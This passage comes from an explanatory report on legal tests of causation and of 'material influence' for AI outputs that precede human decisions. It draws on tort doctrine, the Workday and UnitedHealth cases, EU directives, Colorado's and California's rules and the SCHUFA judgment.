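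No measurement matches "substantial" exactly. The size of an average effect is probably the closest, and a Shapley value could help divide the total between several steps, but neither sets a threshold for a substantial contribution. Suppose an AI score raises the rejection rate from 50% to 54%. One jury might consider four points trivial, while another might consider them serious if the employer rejects 100,000 people a year. Some recent AI statutes use the phrase with their own definitions, so a court can't assume that tort cases explain its meaning in those statutes.

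### Wright's NESS test

The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general test in 1985, building on work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré. Under the *NESS test*, a condition is a cause if it was a *necessary element of a sufficient set* of conditions that were actually present. In the two-fires case, either fire together with dry wood and oxygen is enough to burn the house. The wood and oxygen would not be enough without a fire, so each fire is a cause.

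The test also covers cases outside the wording of section 27, such as the earlier panel of two people and an AI system that voted 3–0 to refuse a benefit claim. No vote was necessary, because the other two would have carried the decision, and no vote was sufficient alone. But any two votes were enough together, and neither was enough without the other, so all three votes count as causes. The Third Restatement's comments contain a similar idea. As the law firm Morrison Mahoney describes it, conduct counts as a factual cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that would otherwise have been enough.

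An analyst can apply the test to software by rerunning it with every combination of inputs and recording which combinations produce the decision. The test is also easy to apply to the vote, because the rule is known. It is much harder to apply to a supervisor, because the same evidence may lead the same person to different decisions on different days. If a flag and a bruise report together produce an investigation 90% of the time, they are not strictly a sufficient set, because a sufficient set must produce the outcome every time.

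Critics have questioned what "sufficient" means even for physical events. The philosopher Richard Fumerton and the legal scholar Ken Kress argued in 2001 that the test is circular if "sufficient" means "enough to cause". If it only means that the result always follows under the laws of nature, the test can pick out things that are not causes, such as a falling barometer that might help to predict a storm. Wright has replied that the set of conditions must match a causal law, in which they produce the result. This helps with fires, where people know a good deal about the laws, but no comparably exact laws describe how supervisors decide.

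The test can also count very small contributions as causes. Suppose an office investigates any family with at least 10 risk points, and a family has 30 points from human reports and one from the software. The software's point and nine of the others form a sufficient set, and the nine alone do not, so the software is a cause. Most people would find this hard to accept. The Third Restatement allows courts to exclude such trivial contributions from the scope of liability.

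### When a later human choice breaks the chain

A defendant may argue that someone else's later decision was the real cause of the harm. Under the Third Restatement, that decision doesn't end the defendant's liability if the harm comes from the risks that made the defendant's conduct wrongful. Older cases call a later decision that does end liability a *superseding cause*.

A supervisor who trusts a carelessly calculated risk score is using the software as intended. The main danger of a wrong score is that somebody will act on it, so the supervisor's decision would not normally break the chain of causation. The result would probably be different if the supervisor knew the score was wrong and used it as an excuse to harass a family. Cases in between are harder, such as when a vendor warns that its score is suitable only for deciding whom to call back, but an office uses it to decide which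 children to remove from their homes.

Laboratory experiments on automation bias can help show what was foreseeable. If trained people often follow a certain kind of wrong advice, a vendor can hardly claim that nobody could have expected it. But how often people follow such advice doesn't determine how much checking a court should expect from the human decision-maker.

Whether a supervisor's decision breaks the causal chain matters only if the AI output was a factual cause. It was not one if the supervisor would have made the same decision without it, unless a special rule such as section 27 applies.

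### A biased report and another person's decision

*Staub v. Proctor Hospital* (US Supreme Court, 2011) may be the closest precedent for an upstream AI step. Vincent Staub was a hospital technician and Army reservist, and two of his supervisors were hostile to his military duties. One gave him a disciplinary warning, and the other later reported that he had broken its terms, which Staub denied. A human-resources executive, whom nobody accused of bias, read his file and dismissed him.

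The appeals court had ruled against Staub because the executive had not relied blindly on the supervisors. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that an employer is liable under the law protecting military personnel if a supervisor, motivated by hostility to military service, acts with the intent of getting an employee punished and that act is a proximate cause of the punishment. The executive's own judgment was not a superseding cause. Even an independent investigation would not automatically protect the employer, because the biased report could remain a cause if the investigator took it into account without determining that the dismissal was entirely justified apart from it.

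The same reasoning would make it hard for an employer to defend itself only by showing that a recruiter looked at the file before following a biased score. A useful test is to give the file, without the score, to several recruiters who are new to the case. If nearly all of them reject the applicant, there were probably good reasons for the rejection apart from the score. This still doesn't prove what the original recruiter would have done without the score. The file may also contain other output from the AI step, such as a summary or interview questions.

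The precedent has important limits. Staub's supervisors intended to harm his career, but software has no hostility or intentions, and its designers may not know that it is biased. The supervisors were also the hospital's own employees, so the case offers little guidance on when an outside vendor is liable. The military law required only that hostility be a "motivating factor", which is easier to prove than a but-for cause. Federal claims of deliberate age discrimination require but-for causation, and in *Sims v. MVM* (2013) a federal appeals court refused to apply *Staub*'s standard to them.

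### Workday's hiring software

*Mobley v. Workday* is the leading American case on AI in hiring. Derek Mobley alleges that employers using Workday's recruitment software rejected him more than 100 times because the software discriminates by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers make the decisions.

In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California allowed the main claims in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* to continue. She ruled that a vendor can be liable as an employer's agent if the employer hands it a traditional task such as rejecting applicants. According to the complaint, the software was "participating in the decision-making process" by recommending some candidates and rejecting others. At this stage, a judge assumes the complaint's factual allegations are true, so the ruling does not establish what the software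 did.

Mobley alleged that he applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. This suggests that no person read the application, but it doesn't show that AI made the decision. A simple rule set by the employer, such as rejecting anyone without a certain licence, could work just as fast. The difference matters because Workday would not be liable as an agent if its software only applied the employer's own criteria. Lin has compared such software to a spreadsheet.

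In May 2025, the same court let Mobley notify other applicants aged 40 or over so that they could join the age claim (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*, 2025). Workday argued that employers differed in how much weight they gave its recommendations. Lin replied that the central question was whether the system put older applicants at a disadvantage, and that the same evidence could answer it for everyone. Applicants seeking an order to stop the practice need only show that they had to compete on unequal terms and intend to apply again, not that they would have got the job. A claim for damages may require more evidence about each person.

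A *disparate impact* claim requires proof that a practice caused a gap between groups. A trial that withheld the AI output at random could measure that effect directly. If employers interviewed 4% of older applicants and 10% of younger ones with the output, but 7% and 8% without it, the output would have widened the gap from one percentage point to six. This would be strong evidence that the output hurt older applicants as a group, but it would not identify which of them lost an interview.

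In June 2026, Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens people out using signs of disability, such as gaps in their employment history, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In November, Workday asked her to stop the applicants from suing as a group. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday says there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the more than 15,000 people who joined the age claim, and that the applicants' own expert declined to give an opinion on causation. It also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and almost 500 that had not.

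That last comparison is weak evidence that the features had no effect. Most applicants for most jobs get a rejection or no reply, and people who join a lawsuit about rejections have probably had more of them than most. If an AI feature cut the number of interviews among 500 older applicants from five to one, their rejection rate would rise only from 99% to 99.8%. Nearly all of them would report the same result with or without the feature, even though it had eliminated 80% of their interviews. A better study would compare similar applicants' interview rates before and after employers switched on a feature. Workday's point that the available data don't include applicants' ages is more serious, because researchers can't measure an age gap without some indication of age.

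Lin is due to hear both of Workday's motions on 9 March 2027. The rulings so far establish what kind of AI role could make a vendor liable, but they haven't determined whether Workday's software played such a role.

### UnitedHealth's care predictions

*Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group*, filed in Minnesota in 2023, concerns software called nH Predict, which estimates how long a patient will need care after leaving the hospital. Families of patients allege that UnitedHealth used it to cut off payment for care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth says the tool only helps plan care and does not decide coverage.

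In February 2025, the federal district court dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. It allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. In its policy documents, UnitedHealth said that clinical staff and doctors made coverage decisions, so the families could argue that it broke its promise if software made them instead.

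The contract claim shows why a court may care who decided as well as whether the result would have been different. If a doctor would have refused payment anyway, the software was not a but-for cause of the refusal. UnitedHealth might still have broken a promise that a doctor would decide. Logs of what the doctor opened, and for how long, would then be more relevant than the software's average effect on decisions. But to obtain compensation for the refused care, a family would probably still need to show that a proper review would have led to approval.

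The complaint alleges that more than 90% of the refusals that patients appealed were overturned. This figure doesn't measure the software's error rate, because only a tiny share of patients allegedly appealed, and they may have had the strongest cases. It also doesn't show whether the software caused the refusals. Managers allegedly told employees to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length. If so, close agreement with the predictions would be partly an effect of this rule, much like the effect of the approval rule in Allegheny County. Researchers could look for a sudden change in the length of stays on the date managers introduced the target.

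### Presumed causation in the European Union

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes some of these facts easier to prove. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but they normally have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage.

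A court must presume causation in two situations:

| What the injured person has to show | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The product was defective, and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect | The defect caused the damage |
| Proof is excessively difficult, especially because of technical or scientific complexity, and a defect, causation or both are likely | Whichever of the two is too difficult to prove |

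The manufacturer can rebut either presumption. Under the directive, a causal link may be too complex to prove if, for example, proving it requires explaining the inner workings of an AI system. A court can also presume that a product was defective if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to.

Suppose scan-reading software has a defect that makes it miss small tumours, and a radiologist using it misses one. An experiment with planted errors could show that missed cancers are typical of this defect. The court would then presume causation without needing to know what this radiologist would have decided without the software. The manufacturer might rebut the presumption with a log showing that the radiologist recorded a final reading before opening the software's result. The radiologist's mistake would not reduce the manufacturer's liability to the patient, because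 the directive rules this out when a defect and another person's act both caused the damage.

The directive would do little for most of the people in this report's other examples. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination or purely financial loss. An applicant who was denied an interview therefore could not use the presumptions, though a patient with a missed tumour could.

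A separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have created a presumption for claims based on fault. Its explanatory text excluded cases in which AI only gave information or advice to a person who then made the decision, on the grounds that the damage could be traced to that person. This would have left out most AI steps that precede a human decision. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

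## Statutory tests of AI influence on decisions

Tort law deals with causation after someone claims harm. Several newer laws apply earlier, using AI's influence on a decision to determine which uses of AI carry duties, such as telling job applicants that software helped assess them. An employer can owe these duties even if it chose the best applicant and treated everyone fairly.

The laws don't all test the same thing. An AI output meets a capability test if it could have changed the decision, but meets an actual-effect test only if it did. A reliance test depends on how much weight the decision-maker gave the output, which can be a great deal even if the decision would have been the same without it.

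Suppose 50 people apply for a job. Software ranks them, and a manager reads every file and hires the top-ranked applicant. Without the ranking, the manager might have chosen the same person or the applicant ranked fourth.

### Colorado's 2024 definition

Colorado passed an AI act in 2024 but replaced it before it took effect. The act covered AI systems that make, or are a "substantial factor" in making, a *consequential decision*, such as one about a job, a loan or housing. The Colorado Senate's *Senate Floor Amendment* (2024) defines a substantial factor as something generated by AI that assists in making the decision and is "capable of altering" its outcome. This definition is much broader than the one in negligence cases, where a substantial factor usually must also be a but-for cause.

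Under a capability test, a software ranking of job applicants would qualify whether or not it changed a particular hire. A regulator could give several groups of managers the same files with different rankings. If the ranking affects whom they choose, it can alter the outcome. A company can also apply the test before it starts using the software, because the test doesn't require reconstructing a particular decision. The drawback is that the test is broad, since almost anything a manager sees before deciding could change a close decision.

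The 2024 act would also have required employers to tell rejected applicants "the degree to which, and manner in which," AI contributed to the decision. It didn't define a unit for the degree. An employer could honestly report an average effect, a Shapley value or a probability of necessity, and these could be very different numbers.

### Colorado's 2026 definition

The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to decisions made on or after 1 January 2027. It drops the earlier act's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, as the law firm Davis Polk notes in *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI act, publishes draft rules*.

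The new act covers technology that "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be a "non-de minimis factor" (more than trivial) in the decision and must affect the outcome, "including by constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying", or otherwise meaningfully altering how someone makes the decision.

ZwillGen, another law firm, reads the second requirement to mean that the output must actually affect the outcome. On that reading, the act would not cover the ranking if the manager would have hired the same person anyway. But the act lists ranking as a way of affecting an outcome, so a regulator could argue that using a ranking to decide is enough.

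ZwillGen's reading fits the words "affects the outcome" better, but it is awkward to apply to the act's first duty, which requires an employer to notify applicants before it uses the technology to materially influence a decision. There is no outcome to examine at that point, so the employer can only predict from earlier decisions or a trial how often the ranking will matter.

After an adverse outcome, such as a rejection, the employer has 30 days to describe in plain language the decision and the technology's role in it. The applicant can also ask for a human review, to the extent commercially reasonable. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence and must not default to the software's output. Only the attorney general can enforce these duties.

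The definition also matters in discrimination cases under existing state law, where the act limits a developer's liability to decisions that its technology materially influenced. A court would be reviewing a single past decision, so a test of actual effect would be easier to apply there than to notice given in advance.

### The attorney general's draft rules

The act allows the attorney general to clarify "materially influence" but doesn't require it. The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026), published in August, offered two versions:

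| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When an output is too minor to count | It had only a trifling, trivial or incidental impact | It was not a substantial factor, for example because independent information played a significantly larger role |
| Evidence that the output was too minor | The decision-maker recorded a judgment before the output was available, never saw the output, decided against it, or applied a documented cut-off | The decision-maker reviewed substantial other information that supported the outcome, and had the authority and knowledge to decide from it |

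Standard 2 uses the phrase "substantial factor" again, but with a new meaning. A small contribution could be a substantial factor under the 2024 act if it was capable of changing the outcome, but it might not be one under Standard 2 if other information played a much larger role.

Both versions presume that an AI output, such as a rank, materially influenced a decision if it concerns the person, the decision-maker reviews it, and it is consistent with the outcome. They also presume material influence if the output screens what the decision-maker sees. In *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, the law firm Fisher Phillips notes that this description fits most résumé-ranking software.

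In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) reports that the Department chose Standard 2 in an interim draft on 6 October and kept the presumption. Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because it applies even to a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same conclusion as the software.

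This objection is right about measurement, because the presumption relies on agreement, and the judge in Dane County agreed with the bail tool in about 70% of cases without seeing its recommendation. But a presumption mainly determines who has to produce evidence, and the employer has the software logs and the manager's notes. The presumption also misses some influence that ends in disagreement, such as when a flag for investigation leads a supervisor to close the case.

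The type of rebuttal evidence probably matters more. Standard 1 lists a choice that the manager recorded before seeing the ranking, which is good evidence of what the manager would have done without it. The evidence listed under Standard 2 is much weaker on this point because it mostly shows whether the manager could have decided independently. The manager in the example read all 50 files, chose someone whose file supported the choice, and had the authority and knowledge to decide. All of this could be true even if the ranking led the manager to hire the first-placed applicant instead of the fourth, because the files of several good applicants would each support a decision to hire them.

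According to Crenshaw, the interim draft also accepts consistently applied cut-offs and "other contemporaneous evidence", so an earlier recorded choice would presumably still count. The rules were still drafts at the public hearing on 26 October, where business groups asked for changes and more time (Law360, *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*). The privacy organisation EPIC and two other groups complained that the draft would let companies evade responsibility.

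### Describing the AI's role

The full August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) gives examples of how to describe the technology's role. In one, an employer tells a rejected applicant that an automated score has the same weight as the interviewers' scores.

Two scores with equal weight can have unequal influence. Suppose an employer averages each applicant's automated score and interview score. The automated scores range from 40 to 90, while the interview scores range from 70 to 75. The interview scores can then change the gap between two applicants' averages by at most 2.5 points, so the software determines the order of any two applicants whose automated scores differ by more than 5 points. The employer could accurately say that it weights the two scores equally, but most applicants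 would take that to mean that the interviewers had as much influence as the software.

Under the same draft, an employer breaks the act if it can't explain how the technology materially influenced the decision. If a fixed formula makes the decision, describing the formula may be enough. But if a manager combines the ranking with the rest of the file, an accurate explanation would need some evidence of how the manager used the ranking.

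### California's human involvement test

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, explains that they cover technology only if it substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning a business uses the output to decide without human involvement. For the involvement to count, a person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

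These requirements closely resemble the evidence in Colorado's Standard 2, but in California they determine whether the rules apply. The rules probably would not cover the employer in the example, even if the ranking decided the hire. At another company, a manager without authority to depart from the ranking would not count as human involvement, even if they would have chosen the same person anyway.

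Training records, job descriptions and software logs are the most obvious evidence for this test. An employer could also check whether managers analyse the output, as the test requires, by planting obviously wrong rankings in test files. If managers accept those rankings, they are probably not analysing real ones either.

### SCHUFA and reliance on a score

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, people generally have a right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing. In the SCHUFA case, a bank refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When the applicant asked SCHUFA about the score, it withheld details of the calculation and argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

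In December 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if another company "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise, applicants could lack protection when a credit agency produces the score and a bank makes the final decision, because the bank might be unable to explain the score and the agency would have no duty to.

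This is a test of reliance. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. The overall agreement rate between scores and decisions can be low even when this is true. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants have low scores, and a bank refuses 196 of them along with 400 of the 800 applicants with good scores. Its decisions match the scores in only 596 cases (60%), but it refuses 98% of the people with low scores.

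The bank might have refused most of those people anyway because of their debts or income. The Court didn't require proof that the scores changed decisions, and it didn't set a percentage that would count as strong reliance.

One hire cannot show whether a manager draws strongly on a ranking. Hiring the top-ranked applicant for 49 of the last 50 vacancies would suggest strong reliance, but notes showing that the manager had carefully compared the files would count against it. It is unclear how far the judgment applies to such a manager, because it concerned a credit score that led almost automatically to refusal.

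### Article 6(3) of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act lists uses of AI that are normally high-risk, including filtering job applications and evaluating candidates. Article 6(3) exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The system must also do one of four limited jobs:

- perform a narrow procedural task
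- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- prepare for an assessment

In practice, "materially influencing" is mainly a test of a system's design and intended use, although the phrase suggests a test of actual effect. The system's provider has to document its assessment before putting the system on the market, when no customer has used it for a decision. Test results from trial users could support the assessment, but so could a description of the system's output.

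The exemption never applies to a system that *profiles* people, which includes using their personal data to predict their performance at work. Software that ranks applicants by suitability normally does this, so it would count as high-risk even if every manager ignored its rankings.

The EU has moved to postpone these high-risk rules from August 2026 to December 2027. The act required the European Commission to publish guidelines with practical examples by February 2026, but the Commission missed that deadline.

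### Exemptions for summaries

Colorado's 2026 act has two exemptions for summaries. Under the first, a tool used "solely to summarize, organize, translate, draft, route, or present information" for human review is not automated decision-making technology. The second covers technology used to summarise, organise or present information for human review, but only if it doesn't produce a score, ranking, recommendation or "other inference" that materially influences the decision. The August notice defined "other inference" as any opinion, characterisation or non-objective conclusion.

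Suppose one AI tool summarises an applicant's career as "Five jobs in six years" and another writes "Shows little loyalty to employers". The comment about loyalty is a characterisation, so the second exemption probably wouldn't apply. The employer could still claim the first exemption by arguing that the tool only summarises. The notice repeats that exemption without explaining when a tool is doing more than summarising.

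The summary "Five jobs in six years" seems to fall within both exemptions, even if the tool left out that four of the employers had closed, because an omission is not a score or an inference. But an omission can change a decision, and experiments have found that changing a summary's tone affects what people choose. The exemptions depend on the kind of output, so even strong evidence of influence might not bring such a summary within the act.

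The 2024 act would have treated this differently, because it included "any content" about a person that someone used as a basis for the decision. One practical argument for the narrower approach is that applicants would probably stop reading the notices if employers had to send one for every translation or tidied-up document. One compromise would be to exempt a summary only when the decision-maker also reads the source.

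Some rankings might also fall outside the 2026 act. It excludes "search" from consequential decisions without defining the word. A recruiter who types "children's nurse" into a database of résumés gets a ranked list, and a vendor could argue that this is only a search. That argument seems hard to reconcile with a definition that expressly mentions ranking, but neither the act nor the August notice settles the question.

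The EU act draws a similar line. Its recitals list indexing, searching and translating documents as examples of preparatory work. A plain summary of a résumé might also qualify, but one that evaluates the applicant could count as profiling. In California, a manager who reads only the summary may not be analysing other relevant information, but it is unclear whether a summary without a recommendation could substantially replace the manager's decision.

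### The same hire under each test

The table applies these tests to the original hire, and to a version in which the AI only summarised the files.

| | What it mainly tests | Ranking changed the hire | Manager would have hired the same person | AI only summarised the files |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's 2024 act | Capability | Covered | Covered | Covered if the summary was a basis for the decision |
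| Colorado's 2026 act, by its wording | Actual effect | Covered | Unclear | Usually exempt |
| Colorado's 2026 act with Standard 2 | Relative role and independent review | Possibly not covered | Probably not covered | Usually exempt |
| California's rules | Human involvement | Probably not covered | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |
| SCHUFA | Reliance | Depends on how strongly the manager relied on the ranking | Depends on how strongly the manager relied on the ranking | Untested |
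| EU AI Act | Intended use | High-risk | High-risk | May be exempt if the summary contains no evaluation |

The 2026 act's wording comes closest to separating a ranking that changed the hire from one that didn't. If a randomised trial found that managers hired the top-ranked applicant in 60% of vacancies when they saw the ranking and 45% when they didn't, the ranking would have changed at least 15% of hires. That is hard to call trivial, even if the managers read every file in both groups.

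On the same figures, when the top-ranked applicant gets the job, the probability that the ranking made the difference could be anywhere from 25% to 92%. A trial could therefore show fairly clearly whether the software generally influences hiring, and so whether to notify applicants in advance, without showing what role it played in a particular rejection.

Many employers have too few vacancies to run a useful trial alone. With 100 vacancies in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 15-point difference would run from about 1 to 29 points. A vendor could combine results from many customers. The August draft proposes that developers explain how to monitor their software, including with aggregate data where appropriate. Those instructions could include this kind of comparison.
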